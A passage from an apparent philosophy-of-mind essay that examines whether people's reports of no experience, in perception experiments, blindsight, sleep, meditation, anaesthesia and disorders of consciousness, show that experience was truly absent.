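Antony and Simon argue from what people can conceive. Psychologists test the question more directly, by showing people something very dim or very brief and asking whether they saw it. If anyone can tell a trace of experience from none, it should be a person judging their own. But a "no" is hard to interpret, because people who must answer "yes" or "no" first have to decide how strong an impression has to be for them to say "yes".

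### Signals and criteria

Suppose a person sits in a dark room and has to say, after each of many beeps, whether a faint light came with it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used for such tasks since the 1950s, assumes that every trial produces an internal signal of some strength. The person answers "yes" when the signal is stronger than a certain value, called the response criterion. Nervous systems are noisy, so the strength varies from trial to trial even when there is no light.

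Suppose the strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no light and on 1 when there is a light. The person's answers then depend on where they set the criterion.

| Criterion | Lights they report | Blanks they report as lights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 16% | 2% | 1 |

Sensitivity, written *d′*, is Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate), where Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0.5 − (−0.5) at the lower criterion and −1 − (−2) at the higher one. Both equal 1, so the person is equally good at telling lights from blanks with either criterion, even though they call 84 per cent of the lights "unseen" with the higher one.

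Some of those lights may have caused no experience, and others a faint one that the person didn't think worth a "yes". The theory can't distinguish these cases because its scale measures the strength of a signal, not the amount of experience. Zero on that scale is only the average strength of the noise, and a signal of 0.7 might come with a faint experience or with none.

A high criterion can also make it look as if people perceive things without experiencing them. Suppose the same person sees two displays and has to pick the one that contains a light. If they always pick the display with the stronger signal, they will be right 76 per cent of the time. On trials where both signals are below 2, so that they would have said "no" to each display separately, they will still be right about 73 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that they detect lights unconsciously, because the calculation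 doesn't depend on any assumption about experience, and the result would be the same if every signal above 0.2 came with a glimmer.

### All-or-none ratings in the attentional blink

Researchers can ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Sergent and Dehaene (2004) did this in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* with the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items for two targets often miss the second if it comes a few tenths of a second after the first. The second target was a word, and participants rated its visibility. The scale had 21 positions, according to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, with labels only at the ends, such as "not seen" and "maximal visibility".

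People hardly ever chose the middle of the scale, though they should have done so often if the blink makes experiences fainter. They either identified a word in the blink as well as a word outside it or didn't detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene took this as evidence for a sudden transition between unconscious and conscious processing, which some defenders of a sharp line compare with water freezing.

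Dehaene (2026) describes a follow-up study in which the first responses in visual areas, at about 96 and 180 milliseconds, were the same for seen and unseen words. The responses diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and two later waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds, were all-or-none. Something in the brain therefore changes abruptly when people report seeing the word. This change might be the start of experience, or it might be the brain identifying the word and holding it in memory for a report. If it is the latter, the early responses to both seen and unseen words could bring a faint experience that people never get to report.

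### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

The scale may also partly explain the all-or-none ratings, since people choosing among 21 positions, nearly all unlabeled, may use only the ends. The psychologists Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard had already developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four categories, each with a description in words.

- **No experience**: no impression of the stimulus, so that any answer about it is a mere guess.
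- **Brief glimpse**: a feeling that something appeared, with no content that the person can specify.
- **Almost clear experience**: an ambiguous experience, with some aspects more vivid than others.
- **Clear experience**: an unambiguous experience that leaves no doubt about the answer.

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues replied to Sergent and Dehaene in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, where they compared methods of report and argued that conscious perception varies continuously in clarity. Several other groups have since found similar results. According to *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception*, people's ratings typically rise gradually as the stimulus gets stronger, and their answers become more accurate as their ratings rise. This is true in hearing as well as vision.

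The rating "brief glimpse" is the closest thing in the laboratory to a trace of experience, but it can be interpreted in two ways. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* notes that a person who chooses it may have had a degraded awareness of the stimulus, or may have been fully aware of a degraded percept. The second case is like clearly seeing an indistinct shape in the mist. Either way the person has some experience of the stimulus, so these ratings are evidence of minimal experiences, not of borderline cases.

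The descriptions also combine two questions, how the stimulus looked and how sure the person is of the answer. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* criticizes their wording as ambiguous. A person with no visual impression but a strong hunch about the right answer fits none of the four descriptions. Researchers also sometimes discard the distinction between no experience and a brief glimpse. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* mentions an experiment that produced so few ratings of "no experience" that the researchers analysed them together with the brief glimpses.

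People who think perception is all-or-none can also accept the intermediate ratings. Sid Kouider and colleagues proposed in 2010 that each feature of a stimulus is either conscious or not, which is called the partial awareness hypothesis. Someone who sees two letters of a word clearly and the rest not at all would then give a middling rating, though nothing in the experience was faint. *Weak experiences* rejects this hypothesis. It found that weak experiences were enough to create an illusory figure, which affected how people saw real lines, and it argues that the experience as a whole was graded. This makes a simple version of the hypothesis less likely, although its defenders could divide the figure into smaller features.

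### Do the task and stimulus explain the difference?

The two sides often used different stimuli. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists experiments in which ratings clustered at the ends of the scale for words in the attentional blink and for numbers masked by an image shown almost immediately afterwards. It also lists experiments in which people gave intermediate ratings to masked shapes, moving dots, faint gratings and letters in the blink. Participants in Sergent and Dehaene's own study gave intermediate ratings to masked words, so they were able to use the middle of that scale. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) failed to replicate the central result in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, where participants used the middle of the scale even for words in the blink.

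Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, suggest that the graded and all-or-none views are each right about different kinds of perception. Awareness of simple features such as colour may emerge gradually, and awareness of meaning more abruptly. In an earlier experiment with Wim Gevers, they briefly showed people coloured digits and asked them to report either the colour or whether the digit was larger than 5. Awareness rose more gradually in the colour task, although both tasks used the same displays.

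This can't be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Kammer (2017), in *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, showed people masked words and asked about their presence, letters or meaning. If simpler features emerged more gradually, presence should have shown the most gradual transition, but it showed the sharpest. They concluded that awareness is neither purely gradual nor purely all-or-none, and that the result depends on the task and the mask. Presence is the question closest to "something or nothing", but its sharp transition doesn't establish a sharp line between experience and none. They measured how quickly accuracy rises as the delay before the mask increases, and accuracy could rise steeply while experience grew smoothly.

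Other researchers have tried to do without ratings. In one version of the attentional blink task, people watch a stream of coloured circles containing two squares and then report the colour of each square. If the blink makes the experience of the second square vaguer, their errors about its colour should get larger. If it sometimes removes the experience, they should guess at random on those trials and be as precise as usual on the rest. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports the second pattern. When the delay between the squares was shorter, people guessed more often but were no less precise on the other trials.

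*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates* offers a different explanation of the same data. The method can measure imprecision only up to a certain spread of errors, beyond which errors look like guesses. The estimated spread was already close to this limit when the squares were far apart in the stream. A weaker signal would therefore have shown up as more guessing, whether or not experience was all-or-none.

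The broader evidence now favours continuous signals. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* tested 112 adults in four kinds of task, including the attentional blink and masking, and a single signal detection model accounted for all the results. The model also fitted data from earlier studies better than the all-or-none models those studies had used. *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, by Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues, found that awareness in the blink can be gradual, though in other conditions it looks discrete. But a continuous signal doesn't require continuous experience. The same model could fit people's answers equally well if experience began at an exact signal strength, such as 0.4.

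### Blindsight

The most famous candidates for perception without experience are people with damage to the primary visual cortex. They say they see nothing in part of the visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess, some can tell where a light is, which way it moves or how a line slants. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who studied a patient known as D.B. in the 1970s, called this blindsight. If these patients really have no visual experience in the affected area, a good deal of perception can happen without it.

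Ian Phillips argued in *Psychological Review* in 2021 that people with blindsight do have some conscious vision. On his view, it is severely degraded and so unlike ordinary sight that they are very reluctant to call it seeing. They have a high response criterion, meaning that they need strong evidence before they report seeing something, like a person who calls most of the lights "unseen" but usually picks the right display. He also cites reports from some patients of a feeling that something is there or that something moved.

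Phillips had to explain a 1997 experiment in which Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested a patient called G.Y. A high criterion makes a person report fewer lights but doesn't change their sensitivity, so G.Y.'s sensitivity should have been the same whether he answered yes or no or chose between two displays. With stationary patterns, however, it was lower when he answered yes or no. Ordinary people looking at very faint patterns showed no such difference. Phillips answers that the patients' criteria are unstable as well as high. If the criterion varies from trial to trial, it adds noise to yes-or-no answers and lowers the measured sensitivity, but it doesn't affect a choice between two displays.

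Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in the same journal. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but they think his explanation is hard to reconcile with several key findings taken together. The important point, in their view, is that the patients' awareness is much poorer than their performance would suggest, even if it isn't zero. They add that a change in criterion can reflect a change in how things look, and not just in what people are willing to say.

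Michel and Lau's relative claim is easier to defend than the traditional one, but it doesn't provide a clear human example of perception with no experience at all, which would have been most useful here. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* shows that such examples can depend on how patients report their awareness. A patient, S.L., who had lost the primary visual cortex on one side, judged features such as colour, orientation and motion in her impaired field. When she had to label each answer "seen" or "guessed", she did better than chance on the guesses, as in classic blindsight. When she used the Perceptual Awareness Scale instead, she did better than chance only when she reported at least a little awareness.

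An earlier study of another patient had reached a similar result, but it had only 33 trials spread over eleven locations and three durations, so the "unseen" trials might have been the ones with the shortest displays in the worst places. S.L.'s results avoid this problem and suggest that her guesses included faint experiences for which a two-way choice had no label. But she is only one patient, and the offer of a "brief glimpse" may have encouraged her to describe a non-visual hunch as an experience.

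### Newer measures

Adding categories to a scale doesn't remove the criterion, because a person still has to decide what counts as a glimpse. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that punishing participants with unpleasant sounds and loss of money changed how they rated the clarity of what they saw. Liu (2025) explains in *Did you see it?* that cautious reporting makes brain activity look more informative about both seen and unseen stimuli.

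In the example of the lights, when the person's criterion is 0.5, the lights they call "unseen" have an average signal 0.37 stronger than the blanks they call "unseen". With a more cautious criterion of 2, the difference is 0.77. The average signal for the "seen" lights also rises, from 1.51 to 2.53. An experimenter who compared brain responses to unseen lights and unseen blanks would find about twice as much "unconscious" processing with the cautious criterion, even though the person's perception was the same.

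Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, object that researchers have known about such limits for decades and still find subjective measures useful. This is a fair point about experiments that only compare clearer with less clear perception, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs a rating of "no experience" to mean that there was no experience at all.

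Confidence ratings don't solve the problem either. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, asked people whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and how sure they were. One group saw lines with arrowheads that create the Müller-Lyer illusion, which changes how long a line looks. For a second group, one kind of mistake carried five times the penalty of the other, and for a third, one answer was correct more often. Penalties and frequencies shouldn't make a line look longer, but they affected people's confidence as well as their answers.

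These researchers measured how a line looked by asking participants to adjust another line until it matched. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) extended this method to stimuli that people may not see at all. In experiments with 505 participants, they showed either a faint striped patch for 25 milliseconds or no patch. On some trials, participants said whether a patch had been present. On others, they adjusted the contrast of a second patch, which they could turn down to zero, until it matched what they had experienced.

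Three things made people say "present" more often: a small circle that drew attention to the right place just before the patch, a rule that penalised misses five times as heavily as false alarms, and a high proportion of trials with a patch (90 per cent). All three also tended to raise the average contrast that people set. This average can rise because people set higher contrasts or fewer zeros, so the researchers separated the two effects with a statistical model in which the signal must clear a "hurdle" before the person sets any contrast above zero. The circle mainly raised the contrasts above zero, whereas penalties and frequent patches mainly reduced the number of zeros, as would happen if people had only become more willing to say that something was there.

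The researchers then removed the present-or-absent question and asked people only to match what they saw. Frequent patches no longer had any effect, but the circle still did. So asking people on some trials whether a stimulus was present had distorted how they matched it on the others. This is good evidence that attention changes the appearance of a faint patch and that expecting one mostly doesn't.

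The method is weakest at the lowest contrasts. The researchers acknowledge that participants might set the contrast to zero despite having a faint experience, because they took it for noise. The difference between a setting of 0.05 and one of 0.1 is some evidence about how the patch looked, but a setting of zero, like a "no" answer, could mean either no experience or a trace of one. So far, the method also works only for simple features such as contrast, not for a whole scene or a mood.

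### Feet in shoes

In all these experiments, people are asked about something they are trying to perceive. It is harder to tell whether they faintly experience things they are ignoring. In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, Schwitzgebel contrasts two views. On the abundant view, held by William James and John Searle, a person absorbed in a book also dimly experiences their shoes, the chair and the traffic outside. On the sparse view, held by Julian Jaynes and Daniel Dennett, people experience only one or a few things at a time, so the reader doesn't experience their shoes until they think about them.

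Looking inward to check doesn't help, because asking yourself whether you can feel your feet may create the feeling. Schwitzgebel compares someone who checks this way to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the door is open.

Experiments on attention don't settle the matter either. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock showed people a cross for a fifth of a second and asked them to judge which arm was longer. Many didn't notice an unexpected shape nearby and said they had seen only the cross and the background. Mack and Rock called them "inattentionally blind". But Schwitzgebel points out that these people might have had a vague experience of the shape, too weak to trigger a response or too fleeting to remember.

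To avoid the refrigerator problem, Schwitzgebel gave 21 people beepers to wear for three or four hours a day on four days. The beepers sounded at random six to eight times a day, and each time the wearer noted what they had been experiencing just before the beep. He assigned people to report on all their experience, on vision, on the far right of their visual field, on touch, or on touch in the left foot only. He interviewed them within a day and explained that "no visual experience" meant having none at all, as with the space behind one's head, rather than seeing blackness.

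Eight of the 13 people who reported on vision said they had visual experience in every sample. The other five said they had none in some samples, and one of the five reported visual experience in only 56 per cent. Reports about the left foot varied more. Two people reported feeling it in 16 and 18 per cent of their samples, and two others in 80 and 92 per cent. Most participants came to think that experience extends well beyond what they attend to but doesn't include everything their senses take in.

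Schwitzgebel would like to agree with the participants but doesn't trust their reports. They may have remembered that there were trees on the left and inferred that they had experienced them. Or they may have had experiences they forgot within a second. The person who reported foot experience in 92 per cent of samples was a philosophy student who had at first leaned towards the sparse view. He said he usually felt his foot only as a small and subtle part of a general sense of his body. He may have discovered something the others missed, or found an idea that made him say "yes" more often.

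The gap between 16 and 92 per cent could reflect real differences in experience or different standards for what counts as feeling one's foot. Testing more than four people would not settle which. In the dark room, an experimenter can at least compare answers with whether a light was present and calculate sensitivity. But the shoe presses on the foot at every beep, so there are no blank trials. Even if there were, a person might detect the pressure without feeling it.

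Brain scans would help only if researchers already knew which kind of activity goes with experience. If they found activity that occurs only when people attend to their feet, defenders of the abundant view would call it a sign of attention. If they found activity whenever anything touches the foot, defenders of the sparse view would call it a sign of mere sensitivity. Schwitzgebel adds that many theories are built on an assumed answer. Bernard Baars's version of global workspace theory, for example, starts from the premise that experience is sparse.

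### The inattentive driver

A person who drives home while thinking about an argument may arrive with almost no memory of the road. They still stop at red lights and stay in their lane, so their visual system is working. David Armstrong introduced this example to philosophy, and many people now use it to argue that much competent behaviour involves no experience.

Schwitzgebel thinks Armstrong took it as evident that the driver has no visual experience. Godfrey-Smith instead reads Armstrong as saying that the driver had "minimal" and "perceptual" consciousness and lacked only "introspective" consciousness, or awareness of their own mental states. On that view, there would be something it was like to drive along the road, although the driver wasn't aware of having the experience. A higher-order theorist would have to reject that view.

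Godfrey-Smith himself sees experience as a broad profile, so he thinks being that driver would feel different without the road and the seat, even if the driver were attending only to tomorrow's plans. He allows that he might be wrong, since attention could be switching between the road and the plans too fast to notice. Something can also change how a person feels without itself being felt. Tiredness, for example, can make a daydream gloomy even if the dreamer feels only the gloom.

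On arrival, the driver would say "I don't remember the road" whether they had no experience of it, a faint one, or a vivid one that they forgot at once. Interrupting the drive would leave less time to forget, as the beepers did, but there would always be some.

Even if the driver had no experience of the road, they were having other experiences at the time, as were the people who missed the words, lights and patches. Reports can show that a person has a faint experience of something, especially if the person says "a glimpse" more often when it is there than when it isn't. Reports can also give some evidence that a person has no experience of something, if the person guesses no better than chance and keeps saying "nothing" when encouraged to mention the slightest impression. But nobody can report a complete absence of experience while it lasts. We can only ask them afterwards, when "nothing"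 may also mean that they have forgotten.

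## Do deep sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury abolish experience or only reduce it?

Many people report nothing when asked afterwards about a period of deep sleep, anaesthesia or unresponsiveness after a severe head injury. They may have had no experience, or they may have had a slight one that left no memory. If people have experience on a fraction *p* of occasions and remember having had it on a fraction *m* of those, they will report experience on *p* × *m* of all occasions. A reporting rate of 40 per cent could therefore mean that people had experience 40 per cent of the time and always remembered it, or that they had it every time and usually forgot. Researchers can try to tell these apart by asking sooner, which leaves less time to forget, or by looking for signs of experience that don't depend on memory.

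### Waking people up

Sleep researchers wake people many times a night so they can ask about experiences sooner. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) sounded an alarm every 15 to 30 minutes while seven healthy adults slept in the laboratory, over a total of 44 nights. Each time, they asked what had last been going through the person's mind. People could describe an experience, say they had been experiencing something but couldn't remember what, or say they had experienced nothing.

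People described an experience in 45 per cent of the 741 answers. In 33 per cent they said they had had one but could not recall its content, and in 22 per cent they reported none. They described an experience after 82 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The rate was 42 per cent for N2, which makes up about half of a normal night, and 23 per cent for N3, the deepest stage.

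Researchers call the forgotten experiences "white dreams", and estimates of how often experience is absent depend heavily on whether white dreams count as experience. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives rates of unconsciousness of 58 per cent for N2 and 77 per cent for N3. Subtracting Siclari and colleagues' rates of described experience from 100 gives exactly the same figures, so they seem to include every white dream. If white dreams are real experiences, experience is absent much less often than that.

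A white dream could also be a mistake by someone who wakes up confused and assumes they had been dreaming. Some brain recordings count against this. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* describes a study in which dreams followed a drop in slow electrical activity and a rise in fast activity towards the back of the brain, whether or not the sleeper could remember what the dream was about. But this result is disputed. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), one team collected recordings and another tried to work out from them which sleepers had been dreaming, but did no better than chance. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* lists further conflicting findings and argues that serial awakenings give unreliable results.

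How people wake also affects what they report. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) reviewed 69 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Sleepers described an experience about 10 percentage points more often when someone called their name than when an alarm went off, and in non-REM sleep the difference was about 20 points. They also described one about 14 points more often at home than in a laboratory. The way a person wakes can't change what they experienced beforehand, so Stucky infers that many people who report nothing have forgotten an experience. But the studies differed in other ways, and a gentle awakening might give people time to start a new experience before they answer.

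He also found that people were no more likely to report nothing after N3 than after N2, although N3 has more of the slow brain waves that many researchers associate with unconsciousness. The averages were 21 and 36 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. He suggests that experiences in both stages may often be too subtle to remember.

Changes in one person's reports are just as hard to interpret. One of Siclari and colleagues' participants never reported "nothing" from non-REM sleep on the first night of a session, but did so 30 per cent of the time on later nights. Interrupted sleep on earlier nights may have made later sleep deeper and abolished some experiences, or it may have left the participant tired and worse at remembering them.

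Behaviour doesn't reliably show whether someone is having an experience either. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* describes patients who partly wake from non-REM sleep and move about, as sleepwalkers do. They reported no experience after 19 per cent of episodes. Episodes typically began with patients opening their eyes, looking surprised and turning towards something, and some began this way even when the patient later reported no experience. Either these patients looked surprised without feeling anything, or they felt surprised and soon forgot it.

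### Experience in dreamless sleep

The philosopher Jennifer Windt argues that a sleeper who isn't dreaming may still have experience. On her account, a dream places the sleeper in an apparent scene, with a "here" and a "now", but a sleeper could have a stray thought or a bodily sensation without any such scene. In the simplest case she describes, the sleeper has only a sense of the present moment and of time passing. In a 2016 paper with Tore Nielsen and Evan Thompson, she criticized the common practice of defining consciousness as whatever disappears in dreamless sleep.

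An ordinary interview would probably miss such a state, because people asked what was going through their mind may truthfully say "nothing" if they had only a sense of time passing. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked people who reported nothing whether they had felt a sense of presence, meaning a feeling of being alive or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. They woke 44 healthy adults from N2 sleep 1,024 times over 196 nights. People described an experience 432 times, reported a white dream 364 times and reported nothing 228 times. When those who had reported nothing were asked about a sense of presence, they said "yes" about half the time on average, so only about one awakening in nine ended with a report of complete unconsciousness.

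People rated their sleep as shallowest when they had felt only a sense of presence, and as significantly deeper when they had been either dreaming or unconscious. They felt sleepiest on waking when they reported complete unconsciousness. So the extra question seems to have separated feeling only a sense of presence from being unconscious.

It is less clear that the bare sense of presence some people reported was a trace of experience during sleep. People who felt they had been sleeping lightly may have inferred that they must have been present. The sense of presence may also have begun as the alarm woke them, since it takes time to wake up enough to answer questions. And anyone with a low enough response criterion could have answered "yes" to the question, just as such people may report a "brief glimpse" in vision experiments that offer that option. Conversely, the remaining reports of unconsciousness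 may include cases where people had a bare sense of presence and forgot it, since it is presumably even easier to forget than a dream.

### Awareness with almost no content

Some meditators describe a state like this while awake, in which thoughts, sensations and the sense of self fall away and only awareness remains. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, uses reports of this "pure awareness" to look for the simplest form of experience. He takes six features from Eastern and Western philosophical writings, including wakefulness, low complexity and availability to introspection. His working hypothesis is that the state has no self, no sense of time and no location in space. But he suggests that it still has some content, which is the brain's model of its own tonic alertness, roughly how ready it is to respond to things in general.

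Windt's simplest case of experience consists of a sense of time, whereas Metzinger's leaves time out. They could both be right, because Metzinger allows that there may be several simplest states. He imagines a million-dimensional space of possible experiences, in which five different kinds of experience each use only three dimensions. The five would be equally simple but would feel different from one another.

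Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, surveyed meditators online in five languages about experiences of pure awareness. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. Each person chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. They settled on 12 groups, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, and gave them names such as "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity" and "Peace, Bliss and Silence".

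Pure awareness might be a trace of experience, or it might be a full experience of something very simple. In Lee's comparison with a lit room, a meditator's experience might be a bright light in a nearly empty room. If experience has degrees, as light has degrees of brightness, a wide-awake meditator could have plenty of it with very little content. But if experience has no degrees, it can be minimal only in what it contains, and pure awareness would be one of the best human examples of a trace.

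The survey suggests that many of these experiences had quite a lot of content. The questions about wellbeing and relaxation received the highest average ratings, and a person can feel peace strongly. The instructions may partly explain this. They asked people to choose an experience in which pure awareness was especially prominent or which they remembered especially clearly, so people would rarely have chosen a faint, featureless one.

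The answers were also only moderately reliable. The questionnaire asked twice, in almost identical words, whether the experience had a "radiant" quality, and only about half of the participants gave two answers within 10 points of each other. The sample can't be used to estimate how common the state is, because the researchers emailed committed meditators, asked them to pass the invitation on, and later used social media to reach relevant organizations and groups.

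Memory is a problem here as well. Metzinger quotes the scholar Robert Forman, who says meditators emerge from these events "confident that one had remained awake inside, fully conscious". They may be remembering the awareness itself, but a person whose mind went completely blank might infer the same thing from finding themselves still sitting upright.

### Squeezing a hand under anaesthesia

Under general anaesthesia, a patient may have connected consciousness, which is experience of the surroundings, or disconnected consciousness, such as a dream. *General Anesthesia* explains that patients rarely remember either, so asking them afterwards misses much of what they experienced. Asking during the operation is usually impossible because many patients receive a drug that paralyses their muscles.

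The isolated forearm technique keeps one hand able to move despite the paralysing drug. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* traces it to Tunstall in the 1970s. After giving the anaesthetic, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to stop the blood flow, then injects the paralysing drug, which reaches the rest of the body but not that forearm. The anaesthetist then asks the patient to squeeze a hand. The cuff can come off once little of the drug is left in the blood, and the hand will still be able to move.

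In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique with 260 patients. Just after doctors had put a breathing tube into the windpipe, 12 of the patients (4.6 per cent) squeezed on request. Five of the 12 squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. No patient remembered any of this when questioned after surgery. The patients who responded were younger on average than the others. In a 2023 study of adults aged 18 to 40, 37 of 338 patients (11 per cent) responded. Earlier, smaller studies often found much higher rates.

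The study by Sanders and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a later report of no experience doesn't establish that there was none. If they had relied on interviews, they would have concluded that none of their patients was conscious at any point, but at least 12 could hear a request, understand it and act on it.

There are still reasons to doubt that these patients felt anything. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia* points out that patients in such studies don't move the free hand spontaneously, as we would expect a frightened person to. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit has proposed that they are in a third state, "dysanaesthesia", in which they are aware of some events but detached from them. A patient might also carry out a simple request without any experience, much as people with blindsight may respond to things they say they can't see. But the second squeeze makes this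 less likely, because it answered a question about how the patient felt.

The patients who didn't squeeze may have had no experience, but they may also have been dreaming, or heard a voice without understanding it, or understood and not cared. The test also covered only a short part of each operation. Schwitzgebel notes that some authors have cited states on the way into or out of sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury as borderline cases of experience, and a patient in such a state might also fail to squeeze.

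### Patients who don't respond

A coma rarely lasts more than a few weeks. Patients who survive it may open their eyes and have periods of sleep and wakefulness but show only reflexes. Doctors used to call this the vegetative state, and many now call it unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows signs of more than reflexes, such as following a mirror with the eyes or moving a hand when asked. These signs may be inconsistent, but they have to occur often enough for doctors to tell them from chance.

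The name "minimally conscious" is misleading for our purposes, because doctors base the diagnosis on minimal *signs* of consciousness, not on a measurement of experience. A patient who can move only one finger, and tires quickly, might have rich experiences. Doctors also miss signs. In a 2009 study by Caroline Schnakers and colleagues, the medical team had agreed that 44 patients were in a vegetative state, but a standardized examination found signs of consciousness in 18 of them.

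Brain imaging can detect responses that a patient can't show by moving. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a 23-year-old woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. The two tasks activated different parts of her brain, the same parts as in healthy volunteers. In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tried this with 54 patients, and five of them could change their brain activity on request. One answered simple questions about his life by imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no".

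In 2024, a much larger study by Yelena Bodien and colleagues combined results from 353 patients tested with brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) had brain activity indicating that they were following commands. Of the 112 who did respond visibly, only 43 (38 per cent) had such activity. The tests therefore missed most of the patients who could demonstrably follow a command, so failing them is very weak evidence that a patient has no experience.

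To pass the test, the patient has to hear and understand the request, remember it, and keep imagining the same thing for up to half a minute. Someone who can do all this probably has much more than a trace of experience. A patient with only a dim feeling of warmth or discomfort would fail, as would a patient with no experience at all.

### The perturbational complexity index

In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't require the patient to understand or do anything. They took the idea from integrated information theory, although their measure isn't the theory's Φ. They reasoned that a brain that supports experience should respond to a disturbance with activity that spreads widely but differs from place to place.

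*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how to calculate the perturbational complexity index, or PCI.

1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for 300 milliseconds.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response came from. It fills in a table with a 1 for each place and moment at which there was a significant response, and a 0 everywhere else.
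3. A compression method, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to rebuild the table.
4. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s.

The compression method reads along a row of digits and starts a new pattern whenever it can no longer copy what came before. It divides 0101010101010101 into three patterns, which are the first 0, the first 1 and the remaining digits, all copied from those two. It divides 0001101001000101, which is just as long but less regular, into six. If *c* is the number of patterns and *L* the number of digits, PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*LH*), where *H* is 1 if half the digits are 1s and smaller otherwise. In a table of a million digits, half of them 1s, 15,000 patterns would give a PCI of about 0.3 and 25,000 patterns about 0.5.

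PCI is low if the response stays in one place or if the whole cortex responds in the same way, because both produce repetitive tables. In the 2013 study, PCI ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 in patients in a vegetative state and from 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set this cutoff in 2016, using 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. The conscious group included people who were awake, people in REM sleep, and people who reported dreams after ketamine anaesthesia. The unconscious group consisted of people in non-REM sleep or under other anaesthetics who reported no experience when they woke. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The researchers then applied it to patients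 who couldn't communicate. The highest value from any stimulated site exceeded the cutoff in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found similar results in an independent sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients had values above the cutoff. A high value in an unresponsive patient is a good reason to suspect that the patient has experience, because only conscious people had values that high in Casarotto and colleagues' reference group.

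A low value is much weaker evidence that experience is absent. Three of the 50 minimally conscious patients in these two studies scored at or below the cutoff despite showing behavioural signs of consciousness. Damage near the coil may weaken the response even if other parts of the brain still support experience. Even a perfect record in the reference group doesn't rule out errors, since a test that makes no mistakes in 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 per cent.

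The more serious problem is that the researchers counted people as unconscious if they woke up and reported nothing, and some of those people may have had a slight experience and forgotten it. If so, the "unconscious" range includes scores from people who had a trace of experience, and a patient with a PCI of 0.25 might have one too. People in the conscious group were awake or dreaming and presumably had fairly rich experiences. The cutoff is therefore well tested for telling rich experience from whatever goes on in people who report nothing, but the researchers had no group with a known trace of experience to test it on.

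Comparing people within a single stage of sleep would be more informative, because differences in complexity couldn't then come from being awake or asleep. *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* did this with magnetic pulses in six people over 29 nights of non-REM sleep. The pulse produced a larger slow wave and a briefer organized response before awakenings when people reported no experience than before those when they reported a dream. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* applied the same compression method to ordinary brain activity, without a pulse, before 99 awakenings from N2 sleep. Complexity did not differ significantly between dreams and reports of no experience. The pulse may reveal something that ordinary activity doesn't, but both studies relied on people's own reports that they had experienced nothing.

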